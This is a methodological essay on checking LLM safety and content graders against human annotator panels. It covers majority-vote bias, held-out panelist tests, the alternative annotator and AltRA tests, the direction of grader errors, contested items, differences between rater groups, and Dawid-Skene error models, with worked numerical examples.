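In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and an LLM judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. The LLM agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed with each other 56% of the time. This comparison favors the LLM, because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single person is. The paper nonetheless describes the LLM as substantially above the human baseline.

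To calculate the size of this advantage in a simple case, suppose there are two labels, and the grader and each panelist are right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One panelist with another | 68% |
| The grader with one panelist | 68% |
| The grader with the majority of three | 74% |
| The grader with the majority of five | 77% |
| A panelist with a majority of three that includes their own vote | 84% |

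The grader is exactly as good as the panelists, but it appears six to nine points better when the tester scores it against the majority vote and scores the panelists against each other in pairs. If the tester instead compares each panelist with a majority that includes their own vote, the error favours the humans by ten points.

Real data show an effect of similar size. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people coded each text. Replacing their individual labels with the majority label raised the LLMs' Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average, even though the texts, the instructions and the LLMs' labels stayed the same.

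*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested LLM graders on software tasks, such as summaries of code. The LLMs appeared to be ahead of humans, but when the human baseline was matched to the LLM's, humans led overall on all three benchmarks. The paper also warns about choosing items on which people disagree, because this alone can make a grader look superhuman. With three panelists and two labels, every split item has one pair of people who agree and two pairs who don't, so human agreement on those items is always 33%. A grader that tossed a coin would agree with each panelist half the time and appear far better than the people. To study contested items, a tester should use one group's labels to select them and another group's labels to score both humans and grader.

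Taking the human agreement figure from another study is also risky. *MindTailor* (2026), a system for personalised emotional support, reports that its LLM graders agreed with one another 66% to 76% of the time, and compares this with human agreement of about 63% in a 2023 study of chatbot answers. But the people in that study judged different answers to different questions. If MindTailor's answers were easier to tell apart, people might have agreed on 80% of them, and the graders' agreement would look much less impressive.

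### Holding out each panelist

The fair method is to remove one panelist at a time and compare both that person and the grader with the remaining panelists. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and the grader each label the same 100 posts as allowed or as violations.

| Panel's labels | Posts | Grader agrees with the majority | Grader disagrees with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 70 | 64 | 6 |
| Ana differs from the other two | 6 | 4 | 2 |
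| Ben differs from the other two | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla differs from the other two | 16 | 13 | 3 |

The grader matches the panel's majority on 86 posts, while two panelists match each other on 80 posts on average. By this comparison, the grader beats the humans by six posts, but holding out each panelist in turn gives a different result.

| Held out | Panelist's average agreement with the other two | Grader's average agreement with the same two |
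|---|---|---|
| Ana | 82% | 80% |
| Ben | 81% | 80% |
| Carla | 77% | 84% |

The grader does slightly worse than Ana and Ben and clearly better than Carla. Averaged over the three rows, its lead is little more than one point, all of it due to Carla. A panelist who often differs from the others lowers agreement in two of the three human pairs but only one of the three pairs that include the grader, so averages over a small panel tend to favour the grader when one member often disagrees with the rest. But Carla may be the only one who has read the policy properly, so the tester should check some of the 16 posts before concluding that the grader is better than any panelist.

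The same procedure works with kappa, weighted kappa or positive agreement in place of exact agreement. To get a confidence interval, the tester can bootstrap by resampling whole posts and recalculating the difference between grader and panelist each time. An interval for the difference is more useful than separate intervals for the grader and the panelist because both figures come from the same posts.

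### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned this idea into a formal test with a yes-or-no result. The test holds out each panelist in turn and compares that person with the grader on each item. Whichever of the two matches more of the remaining panelists wins the item, and ties are common.

With Ana held out, the grader wins on the 4 posts where it agreed with Ben and Carla and Ana did not. Ana wins on the 6 posts where the panel was unanimous and the grader disagreed. The other 90 are ties. The grader is therefore at least as good as Ana on 94% of posts, and Ana is at least as good as the grader on 96%. Calderon and colleagues call these shares advantage probabilities.

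The test then asks for evidence that the grader's share is larger than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the grader is. The null hypothesis is that it isn't. The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n),

where d is Ana's share minus the grader's, s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and n is the number of items. Here d is 0.02 and s/√n is about 0.032. With an allowance of 0.15, t is about −4.1, so the test rejects the null hypothesis and counts Ana as beaten, although she did slightly better than the grader.

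The tester repeats this for Ben and Carla and corrects for running several related tests. The winning rate is the share of panelists whom the grader beats, and the grader passes if that rate is at least 0.5. In this example, the outcome depends on the allowance.

| Allowance (ε) | Panelists beaten | Winning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | Fail |
| 0.05 | Carla | 0.33 | Fail |
| 0.10 | All three | 1 | Pass |
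| 0.15 | All three | 1 | Pass |

Calderon and colleagues suggest setting ε, the allowance for an LLM grader's lower cost, at 0.2 when the panelists are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. In their experiments, nearly every model passed nearly everywhere when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. With enough data, an ε of 0.15 means that a grader could lose to a panelist on 14 more items in every hundred than it wins and still count as beating the panelist. That might be acceptable for sorting restaurant reviews, but lower costs seem unlikely to justify it for a grader that looks for threats of suicide. Calderon and colleagues say that the choice of ε can reflect how serious mistakes are. A safety tester should fix a small value before seeing any labels.

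The test needs at least three panelists, each of whom must rate at least 30 items for the t-test to work. With ε at 0.2, models that passed usually needed fewer than 100 items, compared with 100 to 150 at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some prompt. The dataset closest to safety work contains experts' ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people. GPT-4o beat three of the four experts overall, but on four of the ten aspects that the experts rated, every model failed.

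These models date from 2024, so the pass rates are out of date, but the results still show that passing depends on the prompt as well as on the model. Calderon and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompt and averaged the winning rate over many samples of 100 items. The average rose from 0 to 0.77 for GPT-4o-mini's ratings of summaries, but fell from 0.55 to 0.03 for GPT-4o on the emotional-support ratings.

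The test's most serious weakness for safety graders is that it handles rare labels badly. Suppose 3 posts in 100 are violations, the panel agrees on every post, and the grader allows everything. The grader loses to each panelist on 3 posts and ties on the other 97. With an allowance of 0.10, it beats all three panelists and passes with a perfect winning rate, even though it found no violations. Calderon and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their own data. On one aspect of the summaries, people gave the top score 89% of the time, and the only model that passed was a weak one that also gave mostly top scores. They propose a version of the test that corrects for uneven labels. A safety tester should use that version or run the test separately on the items that most of the panel flagged, and should report sensitivity in either case.

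A careless panel also makes the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to publish how much the panelists agree with one another. Because the remaining panelists are the standard, the best possible grader under this test always predicts their majority label. If most of the panel misreads a rule, a grader that applies it correctly loses points.

### Panels whose members change from item to item

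The alternative annotator test requires tracking each panelist's labels across many items, which conflicts with drawing each item's raters at random from a large pool. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that works without a record of who gave which label.

The test repeatedly draws a bootstrap sample of items and takes three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the LLM's label and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both versions of the panel. The LLM passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than 10%. If the human panel's alpha is 0.70, disagreement can rise from 0.30 to 0.33, which lowers alpha to 0.67. Only two of the three pairs of labels in the mixed panel include the LLM, so it can disagree with people about 15% more than they disagree with each other and still pass.

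In simulations where Omar and colleagues knew the right labels, the test accepted 88% of the LLMs that were better than the people when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the worse ones. On 20 real datasets, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. That rose to 95 when each model used the best for it of up to five prompting methods. The higher number is somewhat inflated, because the same items were used to choose the best method and to test it.

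One of the datasets was DICES, the chatbot conversations rated for safety by many kinds of people. Four models passed when the human labels came from the whole pool and each model used its best prompt. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed with Latinx raters. A failure can mean that a model disagrees with a group more than the group's members disagree with each other, or just that the data were too noisy to rule this out. Still, a grader that passes with the whole pool may do worse with a group that is a minority of it.

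Human alpha on DICES was 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test. The margin grows as people disagree more, and below an alpha of 0.1 even a model that answered at random began to pass.

### Three recent safety studies

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang and colleagues compared an LLM grader, Claude Opus 4.6, with six people working in three pairs. Each pair judged whether 30 chatbot answers broke an assigned rule, such as the rule against flattery, and the grader judged the same 90 answers. The two people in a pair agreed on 88.9% of answers (kappa 0.76), and the grader agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). The comparison is fair because both figures measure agreement with individual people, not with a panel's vote, which would have been easier to match.

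With 90 answers, though, the 95% interval for the human kappa runs from about 0.62 to 0.90, which is too wide to distinguish a grader as good as a person from one that is noticeably worse. Huang and colleagues then ran a larger study with 180 new answers, in which kappa was 0.73 between people and 0.65 between the grader and people. Over both studies, the grader's exact agreement was about four points below the human level. These results support using the grader as a slightly weaker substitute for one careful person, though its agreement varied a good deal from rule to rule.

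These results don't support swapping in another model as the grader. On the 180 answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.59 with the annotators, and GPT-5.4 had only 0.44. The three graders still ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, so a grader can be good enough to compare chatbots across thousands of answers even when its individual verdicts are unreliable.

The study also can't show how many violations Claude Opus 4.6 would miss in ordinary conversations. The benchmark pairs a question with a rule only if Claude Opus 4.6 had already found that an older chatbot's answer broke that rule, so kinds of violation that this grader doesn't recognise had little chance of being included.

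*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on reasoning models' final answers and the reasoning before them. Three people and two LLM graders scored 80 items from 1 to 5 on each of 20 safety principles. A grader and a person gave the same score for reasoning 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for two people. For final answers, the figures were 86.7% and 84.3%. Li and colleagues count a score of at least 4 as unsafe. On whether an item met that threshold, kappa was also higher between a grader and a person than between two people (0.71 against 0.62 for reasoning).

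This again compares pairs with pairs. It is good evidence that the graders were not much worse than these three people, but weaker evidence that they were better. With only three people, one unusual member lowers the human average more than the graders' average, as Carla did. Each rater's 1,600 scores also come from only 80 items. Most of the 20 principles are irrelevant to any given item, since an answer about poisoning food rarely raises a copyright question, and raters who give irrelevant principles a 1 will agree without having judged anything difficult.

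Li and colleagues balanced the 80 items across types of failure, which gives enough unsafe cases to study. Severe failures were rare in their full data, so agreement on the balanced set is weak evidence about ordinary prompts unless someone weights the results. They also tested a different grader from the one they used. They compared each of the two LLMs with humans separately, but in the main study they averaged the two LLMs' scores and called an item unsafe only if the average was at least 4. Averaging probably helps, and they could have used the 80 items to measure by how much.

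In Gupta and Tanwisuth's human check, one rater labelled 105 responses without seeing the grader's labels. The rater and the grader agreed on 72 (69%), with a kappa of 0.56. Without a second rater, nobody can tell whether 0.56 reflects a poor grader, a poor rater or definitions that people apply differently. The 105 responses came from three leading models, while most of the study's data came from ten others.

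One rater can still expose a large problem. "Safe help" means giving limited help instead of a risky answer. "Source isolation" means treating quoted or outside text as information and ignoring any instructions in it.

| Type of response | Same label under all three wordings | Final label matches the human's |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 80% | 35 of 38 |
| Clarification | 79% | 14 of 15 |
| Refusal | 62% | 18 of 21 |
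| Safe help | 48% | 5 of 27 |
| Source isolation | 33% | 0 of 4 |

The human and the grader evidently meant different things by safe help, so the study's results for that category need caution, whichever of them was right. The grader was also least consistent in the two categories where it rarely or never matched the human. The two columns cover different sets of responses, but the pattern suggests a cheap precaution. Before paying a panel, the tester can run the grader under several wordings, find the items whose labels keep changing, and include plenty of them in the test.

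High self-consistency would not have been reassuring in the same way. The grader's kappa with itself across wordings was 0.75, well above its kappa with the human, as you would expect from a model that repeats its mistakes.

### Votes among LLM graders

Some testers take a majority vote across several LLM graders, which helps for the same reason it helps a human panel. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, voting across LLMs raised agreement with individual people by 0.07 in alpha. Omar and colleagues found that a vote over three prompts for the same model passed their test in 83 of 201 cases, compared with 71 to 75 for the single prompts. But Calderon and colleagues found that votes across several models and prompts did no better than one model with a few good examples.

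*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses the majority verdict of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and checks what each model contributes by leaving it out. A model's vote decides the result only when the other two disagree. Every model cast the deciding vote in a meaningful share of cases, and voting reduced the effect of Gemini's greater strictness. The benchmark treats the high agreement among the three as support for the measurement being stable, though a stable measurement may still be inaccurate.

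The benefit of voting depends on how many errors the graders share. Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time on a question with two answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If all three get the same 10% of items wrong and err independently on the rest, the majority is right 87% of the time. With 15% shared, the figure is 84%, and if they share all their errors, it stays at 80%. Adding more graders with the same shared errors doesn't correct them. If every model is too lenient with medical answers, for instance, the majority will be too lenient as well, and more consistently than a single model.

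Models from different companies may learn from much of the same text, so a tester shouldn't assume that their errors are independent. The tester can check this using the panel's labels. Two graders that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of items if their errors were independent, and would both be wrong on 4%. If they agree on 85%, they are both wrong on 12.5%. Some of those shared errors may be the panel's mistakes, because a wrong reference label makes every correct grader look wrong. These items are worth reading before anyone pays for a third grader.

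Verdicts can also be combined by flagging a post when any one grader flags it. Suppose each of three graders catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, again with independent errors. A majority rule catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless posts. The any-grader rule catches 99% but wrongly flags 14%. Both rules are less effective if the graders share errors. The tester should choose the rule before the test, test the combined grader against the held-out panelists like any other grader, and compare it with its best single member on the same items, since running three graders costs about three times as much as running one.

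## Analysing disagreements and borderline cases

Two graders with the same kappa can need opposite fixes, because one may be more lenient than the panel on threats while the other is stricter than the panel on jokes. To find out what is wrong with a grader, the tester has to check which way it errs, on which items, and why.

### Stricter or more lenient

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) counted errors by direction for medical answers. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four chatbots reply. A good reply would mention that something was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the 200 replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. One accepted 52% and the other 70%. Four LLM graders judged the same replies.

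In the table, a lenient error is a reply that the grader accepted and the clinician rejected. A strict error is the reverse.

| Grader | Replies accepted | Lenient and strict errors, stricter clinician | Lenient and strict errors, other clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 17 and 1 | 9 and 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 16 and 2 | 8 and 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 and 2 | 8 and 7 |
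| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 9 and 2 | 5 and 7 |

Every grader accepted more replies than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, and Grok was slightly stricter. The two clinicians disagreed on 13 replies, and the same one was stricter on 11 of them. The evidence that Grok was more lenient than the stricter clinician is also weak, since it was more lenient on 9 replies and stricter on 2, which gives a probability of about 0.07 in a sign test.

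Some of the shortened messages were poor test items because the user's question was still answerable or wasn't a medical decision. These flaws don't seem to explain the leniency, though. The gap between the graders and the human majority was 21 points across all 50 replies, but 29 points on the 28 replies to messages that, in Afrasyab's own judgement, had lost important clinical information.

Combining the four graders did not solve the problem. Accepting a reply when at least two graders accepted it led to 16 lenient errors and 1 strict one against the stricter clinician, about as many as GPT-5.5 alone. Requiring all four to accept still let through 8 replies that this clinician rejected and led to 3 strict errors, about the same as Grok alone. Against the other clinician, the same rule made 5 lenient errors and 9 strict ones. Requiring more votes mainly made the combined grader stricter,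 which helps only if it was too lenient before.

LLM graders are sometimes stricter than people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), they tended to score work lower than human raters did, perhaps partly because they were less likely to award the top level. The grader in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) flagged 748 texts that people had labelled not hateful and passed 270 that people had labelled hateful. Testers therefore can't assume from other studies whether their own grader will be stricter or more lenient than their human panel.

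The direction of a grader's errors may also depend on who wrote the item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own replies, while the other three graders accepted 70% of them on average. Some of that gap is due to GPT-5.5's general leniency, but about 11 points remained after adjusting for it, with a wide margin of error. A tester who uses a grader to compare chatbots should count lenient and strict errors separately for each chatbot.

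How much each kind of error matters depends on the policy. Australia's "broadly consistent" rule, for example, allowed some ratings that were too high but none that were too low.

### Clear and contested items

A panel's votes also show which items people found difficult. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, had five people label each of 10,753 tweets as offensive or not. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, tested a dozen LLMs on these tweets. The first column of results below gives their results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the other two can be calculated from the panel's votes.

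| Panel's vote | GPT-4o matches the majority | GPT-4o matches one panelist | Two panelists match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 94% | 94% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 81% | 68% | 60% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 52% | 40% |

GPT-4o appears to do better than people on the contested tweets and worse on the clear ones. Neither comparison is fair, because the panelists' own votes determined which tweets counted as contested or clear. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* demonstrated the effect by putting a human rater in the grader's place. On code summaries that divided the other two raters, this rater also appeared to do better than them, by a wider margin than GPT-4-turbo did on the same summaries.

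The 100% for clear tweets is just as artificial. A fairer test is to take the tweets on which four panelists agree and check how often the fifth agrees with them. Based on the vote counts, the fifth panelist agreed with the other four 88% of the time and GPT-4o did so 92% of the time, so on these tweets the grader was no worse than a typical crowdworker. But *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* ran a similar check on descriptions of code changes and found that GPT-4 still did significantly worse than the held-out person.

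The tester should read the grader's errors on unanimous items first, because that is where the panel is most likely to be right. Suppose there are two equally common labels and each panelist is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. A 5–0 majority is then right 99.9% of the time, a 4–1 majority 98.5% and a 3–2 majority 80%. If a grader as accurate as a panelist disagrees with the majority, these figures fall to 99.6%, 94% and 50%, the last because the grader's vote turns a 3–2 split into a tie.

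A good overall coefficient can hide errors on clear items. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 between the LLM and the human majority and 0.70 between people, but on items where all the people agreed, the LLM reached only 0.83. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a grader sorted chatbots' reactions to a user's challenge into four outcomes. Kappa was 0.52 between the grader and a human and 0.54 between two humans, which the paper takes as a sign that the distinction is hard. Yet when both humans chose the same outcome, the grader matched them only 44.9% of the time. The figure was 85.2% when the outcomes were merged into two, based on whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, so the grader usually agreed with the humans on that question but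 often differed from them on the finer distinctions.

The share of contested items has a large effect on a grader's score. Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately included many difficult tweets, so 28% of their dataset split annotators 3–2, compared with an estimated 12% of ordinary tweets on the same subjects. GPT-4o matched the majority on 80% of the dataset. If its accuracy at each level of annotator agreement stayed the same on ordinary tweets, it would score about 87%. Dropping the 3–2 tweets from that ordinary mix would raise the same grader's score to 91%, and keeping only unanimous tweets would raise it to 94%.

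Most systems in OffensEval, a 2020 competition, had an F1 above 0.90. F1 combines the share of violations a system finds with the share of its flags that are correct. When Leonardelli and colleagues had five new people relabel 1,173 of the test tweets, all five agreed on 76% of them and split 3–2 on only 10%. The systems' average F1 was 0.915 on the unanimous tweets and 0.656 on the 3–2 ones.

Narrow panel votes can carry information, although testers sometimes drop contested items on the grounds that their labels are noise. Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier on tweets that had split annotators 3–2, once with the majority labels and once with random ones. F1 on new tweets was 0.639 with the majority labels and 0.505 with the random ones. A grader in real use will also have to label contested items, and its output may not show that they are difficult. When Lu and colleagues ran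 each LLM several times, kappa between its runs stayed above 0.75 even on 3–2 tweets. The LLMs' errors on these tweets leaned towards calling them offensive. When the panel had called a tweet inoffensive by three votes to two, the LLMs agreed only 46% of the time.

### Finding the cause

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* points out that when a grader and a person disagree, the grader may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow more than one reading. The tester needs finer categories than these three to decide what to fix.

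| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The grader missed a fact | Show it the passage that the panel relied on | It changes its label |
| The grader misread a rule | Give it the agreed facts and ask only for the label | It still gives the wrong label |
| A human label was careless | Have new people label the item without seeing earlier labels | They agree with the grader |
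| The policy has a gap | Ask its owner to quote the words that settle the case | No words settle it |
| Groups of raters differ | Compare agreement within and between groups | Agreement is higher within groups |

The tester first asks the panelists and the grader which passage decided their label, to see whether anyone missed a fact. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) could do this for hate speech because the people who labelled its posts had also highlighted the words that justified their choice. On disputed posts, the highlights of two people with different labels overlapped by 0.586 on the Jaccard index, compared with 0.568 for two people with the same label. People who disagreed had noticed much the same words but set different thresholds for hate speech, so telling them to read more carefully would not have helped.

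A grader's own explanation is weak evidence of why it flagged a post, so the tester should also delete the passage the explanation cites and run the grader again. If the tester deletes the only threat in a post and the grader still flags the post for threats, that threat was not the reason for the flag.

New raters who check for careless human labels should also receive items on which the grader and the panel agreed. Otherwise they will know that every item is in dispute. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements also gives an estimate of how many mistakes the grader and the panel share. If they make the same mistake on 30 items in 1,000, reviewing only the disagreements will miss all 30 and make the grader's corrected accuracy three percentage points too high.

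*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined all 91 cases in which the majority of three people and the majority of three LLMs disagreed about the intent of a conversation. The people made one systematic error. They often filed a conversation under only one category when several applied, for example labelling a fraud case as financial harm but not as non-violent crime. Scoring an LLM against those labels would have penalised it for following the instructions.

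Whether a disagreement reflects a misread rule or a gap in the policy depends on the policy's wording. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok items that crowdworkers had classified as anti-immigrant or not. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96% of the 81 unanimous items and 72% of the 39 split ones. Some of the disputed items called for stricter immigration policy without insulting anyone, and the expert counted an item as anti-immigrant only if it demeaned migrants as a group. If the written definition includes that requirement, the crowdworkers who labelled those items anti-immigrant misread it. Otherwise, both readings are reasonable and only the policy's owner can choose between them.

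The two clinicians in Afrasyab's study may also have found a gap in the criterion. Afrasyab suggests that one wanted a chatbot to ask questions before advising, while the other accepted conditional advice if the chatbot admitted its uncertainty. The criterion did not say how much advice a reply could give before the chatbot had the missing information, so more practice would not settle the disagreement.

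Disagreements between neighbouring labels often look like gaps in the policy, but it takes strong evidence to rule out grader error. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) had a grader label whether chatbots held their position, partly gave in or fully gave in. Most of the grader's disagreements with a human involved the middle label. Two people also agreed poorly on whether the chatbot held or gave in (kappa 0.395), and the paper concludes that the labels are ambiguous near the boundary. However, that kappa comes from only 30 items, so it could easily be wrong by 0.3 in either direction.

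Going through every disagreement takes a long time. *Observational Equivalence* found that LLMs disagree with one another mostly on texts that also divide people, and suggests having people review those texts first. This takes little effort and finds gaps, but it will miss errors that all the LLMs share, like those on the 8 medical replies above, so the tester should also review some items on which the LLMs agree.

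### Lasting differences between groups

Some disagreements remain after everyone has read the item and the policy carefully, because people from different backgrounds judge the same words differently. *DICES Dataset* (2023), by Lora Aroyo and colleagues, describes a set of chatbot conversations designed to study these differences, the same set that Omar and colleagues used to compare groups. DICES has more than 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations, or roughly 1,900 per conversation, because many people answered many questions about each one. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the raters were demographically balanced, and the questions covered harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy.

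With that many ratings, a tester can compare how often raters agree within a group and across groups. If pairs of raters under 30 agree on 80% of conversations, pairs over 50 also agree on 80%, and mixed pairs agree on 65%, the two groups apply different standards. If all three figures are about 70%, people differ as individuals and age has little to do with it. To see whether a gap could be chance, the tester can shuffle the age labels among the raters a thousand times and check how often a gap as large appears. A five-person panel is far too small for this test.

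Even DICES cannot fully separate the causes of disagreement. *DICES Dataset* says more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences in belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

Agreement also depends on the subject of the items. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) reports an agreement score between Republicans and Democrats of 0.34 on what is offensive in general, but only 0.05 on posts about abortion and −0.01 on posts about guns. Democrats and independents scored just as low on both subjects, so party loyalty may not be the cause. Attributing the disagreement to party would require evidence that members of the same party agree with each other much better.

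When groups of raters differ, a grader will usually agree with some groups more than others. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) uses logistic regression to estimate how the chance of the LLM agreeing with a rater changes with the rater's group. A gap between groups can have other explanations, such as one group having rated harder items. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) therefore compares groups across five datasets and includes possible confounders in its models.

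Two panels can rate the same items very differently. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had an LLM score 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated. The LLM's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other crowdworkers' ratings, so they weren't answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the LLM's scores did.

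High agreement within each panel did not reveal this. It was more useful to check what the ratings varied with. The experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written the summary, while the crowd's depended on the news article and hardly at all on the system. The crowd's ratings were therefore almost no help in judging which system wrote better summaries. Narayanan does not identify the cause, and the panels also worked differently, because the experts saw one another's first scores before a second round.

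### Estimating each rater's errors

A majority vote gives a careless panelist the same weight as a careful one. Statistical models can estimate everyone's error rates from the votes alone, even when nobody knows the right labels. Dawid and Skene published the best-known of these models in 1979. It assumes that each item has one true label and that each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label to items of each true class. The calculation has four steps:

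1. Start by setting the probability of each label for an item to that label's share of the votes.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common each label is and to fill in every rater's confusion matrix.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for each item. For each possible label, multiply its overall frequency by the chance that each rater would have voted as they did if that label were true. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
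4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the model to LLM graders and stops after 200 rounds or when every probability changes by less than one ten-millionth.

Suppose the model has estimated that 10% of posts are violations and that three raters have these error rates.

| Rater | Violations flagged | Permitted posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
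| Eva | 90% | 5% |
| Dan | 60% | 2% |
| Finn | 95% | 30% |

Suppose Eva and Dan flag a post that Finn passes. Multiplying the prior probability of each label by the probabilities of the three raters' verdicts gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.0027 for "violation" and 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.00063 for "permitted", so the probability that the post is a violation is 81%. If Dan and Finn flag a post that Eva passes, the probability is only 53%, although a majority vote would flag both posts. The probability is lower because Finn flags so many harmless posts and Eva rarely misses a violation.

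Dawid and Skene's original model has no measure of item difficulty, so it assumes that a rater who catches 90% of violations is as likely to catch a veiled threat as an obvious one. Later models estimate difficulty too. In a common version for two labels, the chance that a rater is right is 1/(1 + e^(−*ab*)), where *a* is the rater's skill and *b* is how easy the item is. As *b* approaches zero, everyone's chance approaches 50%. When people score severity from 1 to 5, Dawid and Skene's model treats each score as a separate class. *AGORA* (2026) shows that if the underlying quality is continuous, this leaves some error however many items the tester has. It proposes a successor that, in its analysis, beats a simple average of the scores wherever Dawid and Skene's model does.

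A more serious weakness is the model's assumption that raters make mistakes independently, given the true label. Suppose four of five panelists share the mistaken rule that violence without blood is always PG. The model cannot detect that the rule is wrong, so it will estimate that the four are accurate and that the fifth, who follows the policy, makes many errors. It will then give the fifth panelist's correct votes less weight.

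The model can do badly with LLM graders because they share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the model did worse than a plain majority vote on one of four datasets. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM graders. Ten graders with that correlation are worth about 3.5 independent ones, according to the standard formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of graders and *r* is the average correlation. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the calculation ignored shared errors.

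Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure accuracy and find shared mistakes. In Dawid and Skene's model, the tester can set the true labels of about a hundred items to the policy owner's decisions and estimate the rest. The tester should also fit the model only to the human panel's labels. If several LLM graders are included as raters, their shared errors can outweigh the people's votes, and the reference labels will be biased towards the grader under test.

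### The majority label or the full spread

Dawid and Skene's model and the majority vote both assume that each item has one right label. The alternative is to keep all the panel's votes and score the grader against their distribution. A simple way to do this is to score each verdict by the share of panelists who chose the same label. If the panel votes 3–2 for a violation and the grader passes the post, it scores 0.4, whereas flagging the post would have scored 0.6. Scoring against the majority would count a full error. The majority label still scores highest on every item, but a mistake counts for less when the panel is split. It lowers the score by 0.2 on a 3–2 item, 0.6 on a 4–1 item and 1 on a unanimous one.

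*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* proposes a similar score for numerical ratings, called Human-Ceiling Agreement. A grader gets 0 if it agrees with people only as well as a random scorer would, and 1 if it agrees with them as well as they agree with one another. Each item is weighted by how much closer the panelists' ratings are to one another than a random scorer's would be to theirs. Suppose three people rate three items from 1 to 5, and all five scores are equally common in the full dataset.

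| Panel's ratings | Average distance between panelists | Average distance of a random scorer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 |

If the grader gives the first two items a 4, it is 1 point closer to the panel than the random scorer on each, for a weighted total of 2.67. The panelists' own total is 2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67, or 4.44, so the grader scores 0.60. The weighting automatically excludes the third item, so the tester doesn't have to decide which items are too contested to use.

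A grader can also estimate the spread, for instance by giving the share of people who would flag a post. Lu and colleagues took each LLM's average verdict over five runs as its confidence and measured the squared difference from the panel's share. GPT-4o's squared difference averaged 0.05 on unanimous tweets and 0.19 on tweets that split the panel 3–2. On the 3–2 tweets, a grader that always answered "50%" would have scored 0.01, and one with GPT-4o's accuracy that was always completely certain would have scored 0.24. GPT-4o was therefore much too confident on these tweets. A company that wants to send borderline posts to human reviewers would miss this problem if it compared the grader only with the panel's majority label.

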